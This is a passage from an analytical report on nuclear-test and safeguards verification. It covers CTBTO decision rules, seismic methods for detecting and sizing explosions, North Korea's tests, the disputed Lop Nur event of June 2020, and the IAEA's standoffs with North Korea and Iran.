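The separation is also incomplete, because the Board appoints the director general, who works under its control, and sets the budget's limits. Dolzikova has herself accused Grossi of being too forward on some questions and has pointed to the risk that some member states might influence the staff's technical work. A fixed timetable for staff reports would help, because no group of governments could then be seen to have ordered a particular report.

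The test-ban treaty sets a higher voting threshold. Most substantive decisions of its Executive Council will need the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 34 of 51, so an abstention will have the same effect as a vote against. Approving an inspection will need only 30 votes. According to the CTBTO's booklet, the seats are shared among six regions, and at least a third of each region's seats go to states with significant nuclear capabilities or a large part in the monitoring system. One seat per region rotates in alphabetical order. This keeps the main host states on the Council while leaving seats for others.

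Until the treaty is in force, a commission of all the signatories governs the organisation and tries to decide by consensus. Consensus prevents a rival bloc from outvoting any government, but it lets a few governments delay decisions. Mayhew and Höfter describe a long disagreement over paying to maintain the stations. Some states argue that the network is only provisional and does not need full maintenance yet, while others say that neglect will cost more later. After a nuclear test, the commission can meet at short notice to help governments coordinate a response.

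### When rivals send their own teams

Many arms control treaties do without neutral inspectors. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements by who carries them out. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 cases. In multilateral treaties, the parties do so in 53 per cent of cases, a body created by the treaty in 26 per cent, and an outside body such as the IAEA in 21 per cent.

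Institutions run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms in the data, but they are responsible for 9 of the 13 provisions for challenge inspections, which one state can demand because it suspects another. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most between adversaries. That is plausible, since an inspector who works for the accuser can hardly clear the accused. But 13 is a small number, and the data cover treaty texts, not inspections that took place. No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the best-known treaty to offer them.

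Inspection by the parties themselves can be very thorough. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how deeply inspectors can look and whether a state can delay them. The three highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow, led by the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons with 58.7. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which relied on the IAEA, came fourth with 48.8. This is partly because the scoring gave less weight to inspectors' independence than to the depth of their access. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to symmetry, because the two superpowers had equal reason to demand strict checks and equal ability to carry them out.

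That symmetry also discouraged inspectors from abusing their access, because an American team that did so at a Soviet missile base could expect a Soviet team to do the same in America. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States, and most countries under IAEA safeguards could not send a competent team to Russia or the United States even if the treaties allowed it. These countries most need an institution to carry out inspections, and they are the least able to punish it if it takes sides.

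## From signal to finding: North Korea's tests and the disputed event of June 2020

To judge whether a recorded tremor was a nuclear test, seismologists first locate the event, measure its size and compare its waves to tell an explosion from an earthquake. Then they wait to see whether any station detects radioactive gas. North Korea's six tests were large enough for most of these steps to work. A tremor in western China on 22 June 2020, which the United States says was a secret nuclear test, was too weak for several of them.

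### Where and when

Wind, traffic and ocean waves shake the ground all the time, so a seismometer always records some noise. The usual detection program compares the average strength of the signal over the last second or so with its average over a much longer period, and marks an arrival when the ratio passes a set threshold. A lower threshold catches weaker events but also produces more false detections from noise such as passing lorries.

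Another program then looks for one place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations. It calculates when the P-wave from an assumed source should reach each station. The International Data Centre accepts an arrival within two seconds of the calculated time, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026). P-waves can travel about 16 kilometres in two seconds, but the timing errors largely cancel when there are dozens of stations on every side of the source.

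Seismologists can locate an event more precisely by comparing it with earlier events at the same spot. Cross-correlation, which the Columbia seismologists used to search the records of May 2010, can also measure small differences in arrival times between neighbouring explosions. Kitov (2021), in *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests*, reports that this method puts the last five North Korean tests inside a circle about two kilometres wide. The first test took place about 2.5 kilometres away, under a different mountain.

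Besides location and depth, the time of an event is sometimes a clue to its cause. By the centre's estimates, North Korea's last three tests all began within about a second of the half-hour, a pattern that would not be expected of earthquakes.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces strong S-waves and long rolling waves along the surface. S-waves shake the ground at right angles to the direction they travel. An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction for a fraction of a second, so it produces relatively strong P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock as they pass.

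Seismologists measure this difference by comparing an event's magnitude on two scales. Body-wave magnitude (mb) comes from P-waves that vibrate about once a second. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) comes from rolling waves that take about 20 seconds per cycle. One unit on either scale means ground motion ten times as large. For the North Korean tests from 2009 onwards, mb exceeds Ms by 0.9 to 1.2 units. In a typical shallow earthquake, the two magnitudes are much closer.

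A small explosion may produce surface waves too weak to measure, as North Korea's first test did. In such cases, analysts compare P-waves with Lg waves, which are mostly S-wave energy trapped in the Earth's crust and are strong at stations within about a thousand kilometres.

North Korea's test site allows an unusually clean comparison between explosions and aftershocks. The rock damaged by the bombs has kept settling since 2016, and Kitov counted about a hundred small aftershocks in a 2021 paper. Waves from the aftershocks and the explosions travel almost the same path to the same two stations, one in Russia and one in South Korea, each roughly 400 kilometres away. When Kitov filtered the explosion recordings to keep only frequencies of three to six vibrations a second, the P-waves stood out and the Lg waves almost disappeared. In one of the largest aftershocks, from October 2017, the Lg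 wave was the biggest at every frequency. The paths were nearly the same and the instruments were identical, so the difference must come from the source.

Most suspicious events have no such nearby events to compare them with. The ratio of P-waves to Lg waves also varies with the rock the waves travel through, so a value that indicates an explosion in Korea may not indicate one elsewhere.

### From magnitude to yield

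An explosion's yield is its energy, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. Seismologists estimate it with a formula of this kind:

mb = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For explosions in hard rock, b is about 0.75, so an increase of one unit in magnitude corresponds to a yield more than twenty times as large. The value of a depends on the region. It is about 4.45 for the old, stable crust around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and about 4.05 for Nevada, where hot rock below the crust absorbs more of the P-wave.

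North Korea's 2006 test had an mb of 4.08. With the Semipalatinsk value, the logarithm of the yield is (4.08 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or −0.49, which gives 0.3 kilotons. The Nevada value gives 1.1 kilotons. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3.4 whatever the size of the explosion. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes either estimate by about a third.

This difference between regions helps explain why the United States charged in the 1980s that Soviet tests had exceeded the agreed limit of 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton bomb at Semipalatinsk would register about magnitude 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada value without correction would estimate its yield at more than 500 kilotons.

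Depth adds to the uncertainty about yield, because the weight of the overlying rock holds back the explosion and usually weakens the signal. Kitov puts the last two North Korean tests between 1 and 1.5 kilometres down. The Americans and Soviets calibrated their formulas in 1988 by measuring each other's bombs up close, but nobody outside North Korea has an independent measurement of the yield of any test there.

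### How small an explosion the network can find

The CTBTO's threshold of about 500 tonnes is a global figure. The real threshold varies from place to place with background noise and the number of nearby stations. One way to find it is to count earthquakes. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones by a fairly steady ratio, roughly ten to one for each unit of magnitude. If the official list holds fewer small events than the ratio predicts, the network is missing some.

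Kitov's 2026 paper applies this check to a large block of Central Asia that includes China's test site at Lop Nur. The centre has listed more than 5,000 events in this block since 2003, but the list is incomplete below about magnitude 4.0. The formula above converts that magnitude to a yield of about 250 tonnes with the Semipalatinsk value and 860 tonnes with the Nevada value, so 500 tonnes is a fair summary for this region.

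Analysts can detect weaker signals when they know what to look for. In theory, an array of 16 seismometers can detect a signal four times weaker than a single instrument can, though the gain is smaller in practice. Matching new recordings against those of a known event lowers the detection threshold by about a factor of ten. In trials of this method on the network's own data, the centre's analysts confirmed enough extra events that including them would have lengthened the official bulletin by 50 to 70 per cent. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that two experts at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, wrote in 2020 that recordings of past tests might let the network detect new ones with yields as low as a few tonnes. But matching can detect signals too faint for analysts to compare their P-waves and S-waves.

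A state can also try to hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. The pressure spreads over a wide wall, so the rock flexes instead of shattering, which weakens the seismic signal. Kitov estimates that a bomb of about one kiloton would need a cavity some 20 metres in radius. The Soviet Union set off a decoupled test at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, that no seismic station outside the country recorded.

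How much a cavity muffles an explosion depends on its shape and on the rock. The largest reduction on record, in salt, made a bomb appear 70 times smaller. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, gives an expected factor of 20 to 40 in other rock. For long, tunnel-like cavities, experiments with chemical explosives suggest a factor of only 5 to 10. Hard rock also has cracks through which radioactive material can escape, so air monitoring may still detect a test that seismometers miss.

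### Six tests in North Korea

The magnitudes below are the International Data Centre's, from Kitov's 2021 paper. The yields come from the formula and show only how wide the range is. The Semipalatinsk value is first and the Nevada value second. The last two columns follow CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*.

| Date | mb | Ms | Rough yield (kilotons) | Stations that recorded it | Xenon at the network's stations |
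|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.08 | None | 0.3 to 1.1 | More than 20 seismic | Yellowknife, Canada |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.51 | 3.56 | 1.2 to 4.1 | More than 60 seismic | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.92 | 3.95 | 4 to 15 | 94 seismic, 2 infrasound | Takasaki, Japan, and Ussuriysk, Russia |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.82 | 3.92 | 3 to 11 | No figure | None listed |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.09 | 4.17 | 7 to 24 | No figure | None listed |
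| 3 September 2017 | 6.07 | 4.91 | 145 to 490 | More than 100 of all types | None listed |

The number of stations detecting the tests grew partly because the explosions got larger and partly because the CTBTO was still building its network. About 60 per cent of the network was working in 2006 and about 75 per cent in 2009.

Proving that North Korea's 2006 explosion was nuclear required airborne evidence. Two weeks after the test, the station at Yellowknife, 7,500 kilometres away, measured more xenon-133 than usual. Analysts ran a weather model backwards and found that the reading was consistent with a release from the test site. This would have been weak evidence on its own, because xenon-133 has other sources.

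Sweden and the United States also had their own evidence. Sweden's defence research agency flew equipment to South Korea and began sampling within three days, and all its samples contained radioactive xenon. American intelligence announced that air it had collected two days after the test contained radioactive debris, and put the yield at less than a kiloton, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test*. The three results came from different instruments and at least two separate chains of custody, which matters more for acceptance than the strength of any one result.

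In 2009 the explosion was larger than in 2006 and the network denser, but no station found xenon that analysts could link to the test, and no government reported any. By one estimate North Korea had contained more than 99.9 per cent of the radioactive material. It may have learned from the 2006 test or been lucky. A larger explosion can also be easier to contain, because the rock it compresses closes more tightly around the cavity. The xenon isotopes used to detect tests have half-lives of between eight hours and about twelve days, so there was little point in searching after a few weeks.

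The missing xenon left doubt about whether the bomb was nuclear. Geoffrey Forden, a scientist at MIT, calculated that four 10-ton truckloads a day could fill an underground room with 2,500 tons of TNT in about two months, perhaps without anyone noticing. Paul Richards, the Columbia seismologist, thought such a bluff technically possible but highly implausible, because all the TNT would have had to explode at once and the deliveries would have been noticed. Richards's view is more convincing, though it rests on what satellites would probably have seen, which is weaker evidence than a radioactive sample. American intelligence agencies said only that the explosion was "probably" nuclear.

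The station at Takasaki detected two forms of radioactive xenon 55 days after the 2013 test, and Ussuriysk detected smaller amounts soon afterwards. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, so less than a thousandth of the original amount was left. Xenon-131m has a half-life more than twice as long. Because the two decay at different rates, their ratio could be used to estimate when the explosion happened, and the estimate was close to the date of the test. The gas had probably collected underground until a tunnel leaked or somebody opened one. Without these late detections, there would have been no radioactive evidence of the 2013 test, as there was none of the 2009 test.

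### What agreement over North Korea proves

Governments agreed quickly about all six explosions. The UN Security Council condemned North Korea after the 2006 test and imposed further sanctions after the 2009 test. Russia and China could have vetoed the sanctions but did not.

North Korea announced every test itself, and gave six days' notice of the first, so no government had to choose between the network's data and a denial. This makes the network's record on these tests less impressive than it looks. In 2009 the Security Council acted without the one kind of evidence that proves an explosion was nuclear, because North Korea's announcement filled the gap. If North Korea had insisted that a munitions store had blown up, Forden's scenario of truckloads of TNT would have become a serious argument, and an ally looking for a reason to block sanctions could have used it.

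No major power stood to gain by defending North Korea's account. North Korea was outside the treaty, and Russia and China had their own reasons to dislike nuclear tests near their borders.

The six tests show that states accept the recordings and the analysis when they have no incentive to reject them. In 2013 the CTBTO gave its members data before North Korea announced the test, so they first learned of the explosion from the network. States can also use the data to check a claim. North Korea called its January 2016 test a hydrogen bomb, but the centre measured a slightly smaller magnitude than in 2013, when North Korea had made no such claim, so anyone with the recordings could see a reason for doubt. Where governments and scientists have disagreed, as over the claimed test of May 2010, the evidence was much weaker and North Korea had announced nothing.

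### The American accusation

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "China conducted one such yield-producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. He said China had used decoupling to hide its tests and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty.

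Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, answered the same day in a statement (CTBTO, 2026). He said the network had detected no event on the day of the alleged test "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this. He also gave the 500-tonne threshold. On 11 February, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. The previous October, President Trump had ordered American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries.

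On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told a Washington think tank that the CTBTO network's station at Makanchi, Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he said the data did not fit a mining blast and were "entirely not consistent with an earthquake".

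In another statement that day, Floyd said the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 GMT. The CTBTO published rough coordinates for both. Floyd said the events were far below the 500-tonne level, so nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Floyd's two statements are compatible if the first meant only that no event had met the centre's criteria for a possible test. But readers in Beijing could take the first as clearing China, and readers in Washington could take the second as a retreat. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) found it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned the two tremors at first. Osugi also suspected some contact with the Americans, because the second statement came out on the day of Yeaw's talk. The CTBTO said it was answering further questions from the press. It could have avoided the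 suspicion by giving the times, coordinates and threshold together in its first statement.

Two days later the Norwegian institute NORSAR published its own analysis. It had found the signal, with P-waves strong compared with the S-waves, as an explosion would produce. It added that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated the size at the equivalent of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. The formula for yield gives about 5 to 18 tonnes for magnitude 2.75, though it should not be relied on heavily for explosions so small.

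### Why one station is not enough

When only one station records an event, analysts have to get both the distance and the direction from the same array, and they have nothing to check the location against. At 720 kilometres, an error of one degree in direction shifts the estimated location by about 13 kilometres, and for a weak signal the error can be several degrees.

The CTBTO has published two sets of coordinates for the June 2020 event, almost 60 kilometres apart. Osugi puts both well over 100 kilometres from the test site. But *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, places the event beneath the site. It says that national stations also recorded the event, but does not name them.

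The SWP paper argues that the 12-second gap fits a decoupled test, with the bomb exploding first and the roof of its cavity then falling in. A cavity collapsed 8.5 minutes after North Korea's sixth nuclear test and produced a magnitude 4.1 tremor, although Kitov reports no collapse for months after the three tests before it. But a collapse happens at the site of the explosion, so the theory requires the CTBTO's coordinates to be wrong by tens of kilometres. An error that large is possible with one station, but it would leave little reason to be sure that the event was at Lop Nur. A pair of small earthquakes could also explain the gap.

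The argument about size has a similar weakness. The US State Department estimates the event at 10 tonnes. The SWP paper multiplies this by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tonnes, and concludes that so large an explosion was probably nuclear. This assumes that the blast took place in a cavity, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Without a cavity, a few tonnes of ordinary explosive would be enough, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright says in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). With one, the estimate would still depend on how well the cavity muffled the blast. It would be only 50 to 100 tonnes if the cavity were shaped more like a tunnel, and 700 if it were as effective as the best one in salt.

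Experts disagree on which rock to assume. Rodgers and Bermudez say in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the site lies in a salt lake and suits decoupling, while Liang says China carried out its known tests there in granite and other rock.

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that the site is large and that China could have tested elsewhere or left no visible trace. The nearest earthquake in public catalogues on the day of the disputed event was a magnitude 4.1, about 200 kilometres away and more than an hour later.

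Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 by matching them against 76 known events in the region. The official bulletin listed one event there in those three days, apparently the same earthquake. The matching program found 30, twelve of them on 22 June. Most fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining, and they clustered in places already known for tremors. Analysts have not reviewed them, and Kitov does not link any of them to the signals at 09:18. His search shows that many events in that part of China fall below the official bulletin's threshold, so an accuser could choose from many innocent ones.

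There are also reasons to take the charge seriously. China has carried out only 45 known tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States, so its weapon designers have more to learn from new ones. It has been digging tunnels and shafts at Lop Nur for several years, though Russia and the United States have also been building at their own sites. American officials may also have evidence from intercepted conversations or from aircraft that sample the air, but they have not said whether they do.

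### What each side accepts

The CTBTO's design has worked in one respect, since nobody in this dispute has publicly called the recording a fake. The station is in Kazakhstan, its data go to every member state, and NORSAR found the signal for itself. In its published denials, China attacks the American accusation and American motives but does not dispute the seismogram.

Estimates of the event's size agree within a factor of five, which is good for so weak a signal, but its location matters more and is still unresolved. China could probably settle that. Its earthquake administration runs a large network of seismometers that outsiders mostly cannot use, and Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have relevant records. An innocent country would seem to have every reason to publish them, but refusing does not prove guilt, since a government may also not want to concede that it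 must answer each American charge with data. By refusing, though, China loses some of the benefit that shared monitoring offers an innocent state.

No shared evidence establishes the cause of the June 2020 event. In the Kara Sea case the recordings were good enough to clear Russia of testing, but here they are too weak to show whether China carried out a test. The CTBTO's staff therefore reported only the times, the approximate locations and the limit of what the network can identify. Each government's view still depends on its opinion of Washington and Beijing.

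A penalty is even more remote. According to the SWP paper, the American law that suspended nuclear testing in 1992 allows the United States to resume if another state tests. An official who wants to test therefore gains from a finding against China, and in his Geneva speech DiNanno mentioned Trump's order to resume testing just before he turned to China. Even people who take the charge seriously reject a return to testing as the response. The SWP paper argues that China would gain most from it. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest visits to the American, Russian and Chinese sites and, if the United States insists on testing, an agreement that permits very small tests under observation.

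Rodgers and Bermudez add that the treaty never defined a nuclear explosion, which could matter if the event turned out to be a tiny one. The United States draws the line at a self-sustaining chain reaction. Liang writes that all the negotiators understood the ban this way, so the disagreement may be smaller than Rodgers and Bermudez suggest. Still, no instrument far from the site could detect a blast barely over that line.

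On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. The Energy Department said the data would help check its models and improve its detection software, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*. The experiment may show what a muffled blast looks like at a distance, and perhaps whether the 2020 signal resembles one. If the results stay in American laboratories, they will only strengthen the US government's existing belief in the charge. The United States could give the recordings to the International Data Centre, where Chinese and Russian analysts could test the method themselves.

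### The inspectors who cannot go

The treaty allows for an on-site inspection when the network cannot explain a signal. The CTBTO (2025) wrote when it announced its latest inspection exercise that "the final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground." If the Executive Council approved a request, up to 40 inspectors could search an area for as long as 130 days. They would look from the air for fresh damage and place seismometers to detect aftershocks, which continued for years at North Korea's site. They would also sample gas from the soil, including argon-37, which forms when a bomb's neutrons strike calcium in the rock. Other instruments would measure gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, which change over a hidden cavity. The inspectors could also drill into the cavity for radioactive rock, the strongest proof of a nuclear explosion, if the Council approved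 drilling in a further vote.

None of this can happen until the treaty enters into force, which requires both the United States and China to ratify it. Osugi suggests that the treaty's procedure for demanding an explanation, also unavailable until then, might have removed the suspicion, as might a Chinese notice of planned explosions. A notice would probably not have helped, because the treaty asks for one only for explosions of 300 tonnes or more. China could still invite inspectors or foreign scientists before the treaty enters into force, but such invitations have a poor record. China and Russia declined when the Biden administration invited observers from the other nuclear powers to the Nevada site, according to the SWP paper.

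An inspection would also have to start in the right place. Summers and Bramnik note in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* that the treaty limits the inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres. The Protocol also forbids it to stretch more than 50 kilometres in any direction. The CTBTO's two sets of coordinates for June 2020 are too far apart to fit inside one area. The United States would presumably ask to inspect the test site itself and justify the choice with intelligence that it would have to show to the Council.

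Some of the evidence has also decayed. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days and the useful xenon isotopes decay even faster, so after six years inspectors would find neither. They could still find a cavity and the long-lived material inside it, but only if they knew where to drill. If the treaty had been in force in 2020, a team could have arrived within days of a request, when the gas might still have been seeping out of the ground.

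The CTBTO practises on-site inspections anyway. It scheduled a six-week exercise in Namibia's Erongo Region from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). It is only the third on this scale in 30 years, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to an official cited in Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Such exercises test whether the instruments work together in a desert and whether the teams can search a large area in time. But Namibia invited the inspectors and has nothing to hide from them. China would have the right to shield sensitive installations at Lop Nur that were unrelated to the suspected test, and inspectors would have to argue with China, building by building, about which those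 were.

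## When the inspected state stops cooperating: the IAEA in North Korea and Iran

North Korea refused entry to IAEA inspectors in 1993, and Iran has kept them out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. Both governments said the agency was serving their enemies. In each case the IAEA's Board declared the state in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, but the inspectors still did not reach the sites they most wanted to see.

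### North Korea's declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, cites reports that the Soviet Union had demanded this in return for power reactors, which it never delivered. The treaty allowed 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. On 4 May 1992, a few weeks after the agreement took effect, North Korea sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and installations.

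The list included a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It was a reprocessing plant, where chemists dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate the plutonium. According to IPPNW (2023), an international group of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, North Korea said it had used the plant only once, in March 1990, on damaged fuel rods from a small reactor, and had obtained only grams of plutonium. North Korea gave inspectors samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste left over from separating it.

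In July 1992 laboratory results began to contradict North Korea's declaration that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Laboratories can date plutonium on the same principle as uranium particles, by measuring the americium that builds up after purification. IPPNW reports that the agency found differing amounts of americium in North Korea's samples. A single separation should have left about the same proportion in all of them. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in April 1993 that the analyses suggested several separations (IAEA 1993).

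The plutonium also did not match the waste. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so the product and the waste from one batch should have the same mix. Blix compared the two to mismatched gloves. The mismatch meant that there had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere.

The samples were therefore strong evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium it had not declared, but they could not show how much. Isotopes can identify the batch a sample came from, but not the size of the batch. Blix said there might be grams, which would fit a laboratory experiment, or kilograms, which could be enough for a bomb.

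Inspectors could learn more from the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Separating 8 kilograms, which the IAEA defines as a significant quantity, would therefore leave about 1,600 cubic metres.

### A request to see two more sites

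In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials briefly visit two sites at Yongbyon. The officials concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other appeared to be a one-storey building that held military equipment, but satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, now hidden by landscaping, whose layout suggested a waste store. Later pictures showed that earth covered another apparent waste site nearby, the road to it was gone, and trees and shrubs had been newly planted. According to Fischer, the United States supplied the pictures.

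Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, he requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The standard safeguards agreement allows one when the information a state provides is not enough for the agency to do its job. The agency had never requested a special inspection at an undeclared site.

North Korea refused to let the agency inspect the sites, saying that they were military and that the agency was using information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts and that military use did not exempt a building from inspection. It also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets.

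The agency's argument was sound, because the samples gave it reason to question North Korea's declaration even without the American photographs. It used the photographs to decide where to look, as it later did in Syria. But its inspectors never took samples at the two North Korean sites, so the evidence about what was there still came from the United States, which North Korea regarded as an enemy.

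The agency's Board met in closed session in late February. Staff explained the discrepancies to the members and showed them the pictures, although the agency normally keeps its measurements confidential. The Board adopted without a vote a resolution calling on North Korea to admit the inspectors.

On 10 March North Korea said that it could not consider an inspection during a joint American and South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced that it was leaving the NPT. It said it would not change its mind until the United States stopped threatening it with nuclear weapons and the IAEA's staff returned to "independence and impartiality". Blix pointed out that withdrawal takes three months and that the safeguards agreement applied in the meantime. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and declared that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been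 diverted.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, just before it was due to take effect, and then claimed a "unique" status under the treaty. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (1994), it argued that inspectors should check only that nobody had diverted material since February 1993. That would have left open how much plutonium North Korea had made earlier. Under the Agreed Framework, its 1994 deal with the United States, the IAEA would similarly start by monitoring a freeze on North Korea's reactors and reprocessing plant, and wider inspections would come later, according to NTI.

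Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who helped negotiate North Korea's safeguards agreement, told NK News that the country probably has "residual angst" about the agency because it was caught under-reporting. If she is right, the agency lost North Korea's cooperation because its measurements were accurate enough to reveal the under-reporting. She thinks North Korea is unlikely to invite inspectors back except as part of a larger deal.

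### Iran since June 2025

The dispute with Iran also began with samples. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took swipe samples at three sites that Iran had not declared. Rauf (2025), who formerly headed verification policy at the agency, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the inspectors concluded from uranium traces that material and equipment from an old programme had been there and that Iran might have moved them elsewhere. Iran's explanations did not satisfy the inspectors.

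On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because of its "many failures" to cooperate with this inquiry. Nineteen of the 35 members voted in favour, three against, and eleven abstained. The Board also repeated its 1993 formula that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The main events since then, mostly as the agency set them out in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), are:

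- From 13 to 24 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and later withdrew all its inspectors for their safety.
- On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran's Supreme National Security Council would decide on each request for access.
- On 9 September Rafael Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. By November Iran had let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*.
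- Late in September Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions on Iran. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.
- On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, two days after Grossi had attended indirect talks between American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva.
- On 10 June the Board demanded access and "complete information" about the uranium. The vote was 21 to 3, with ten abstentions, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).
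- In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. Russia, China and Niger voted against, as they had in June.
- On 13 November Grossi reported that he still could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. At the Board meeting six days later, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling".

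The Board took fifteen months to report its finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, although the IAEA's Statute requires it to report such findings. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors explain that the Board had repeatedly delayed the referral to give Iran time to change course. The referral may achieve little, since Russia and China can veto any new measures.

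### What it means to lose track of 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, its most highly enriched material. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the other eight from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records. The agency cannot say how much exists now, where it is or what form it is in.

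The agency has therefore lost continuity of knowledge. Without seals, cameras and regular visits to show that nothing has changed, the old measurements are only a starting point for a new count. The agency aims to detect diversion of such material within a month, but by November 2026 it had not seen this stock for seventeen months.

The stock is also easy to move. Rauf writes that it would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across, so one lorry could probably carry all of it. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and would explain them later. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles carried.

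In June 2026 Grossi said there was a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still where it had been before the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the stock probably survived, though both views are informed guesses.

If Iran let the inspectors back, they could start from the agency's records from just before the war, which Rauf says include a count of the tagged cylinders, sorted by quantity and enrichment. If every cylinder turned up with its seal intact, inspectors could confirm most of the stock by checking and weighing the cylinders.

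Damaged cylinders would be much harder to account for. Suppose the stock was in 16 equal cylinders, and Iran showed inspectors twelve intact ones and a pile of contaminated rubble where it said the other four had burst. Those four would have held about 110 kilograms of uranium, including 66 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than two and a half significant quantities. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air, so the remains would be spread through broken concrete and soil. Samples could prove that uranium enriched to 60 per cent had been there but, as in North Korea, could not show how much. A state that had removed three of the four cylinders could leave similar rubble.

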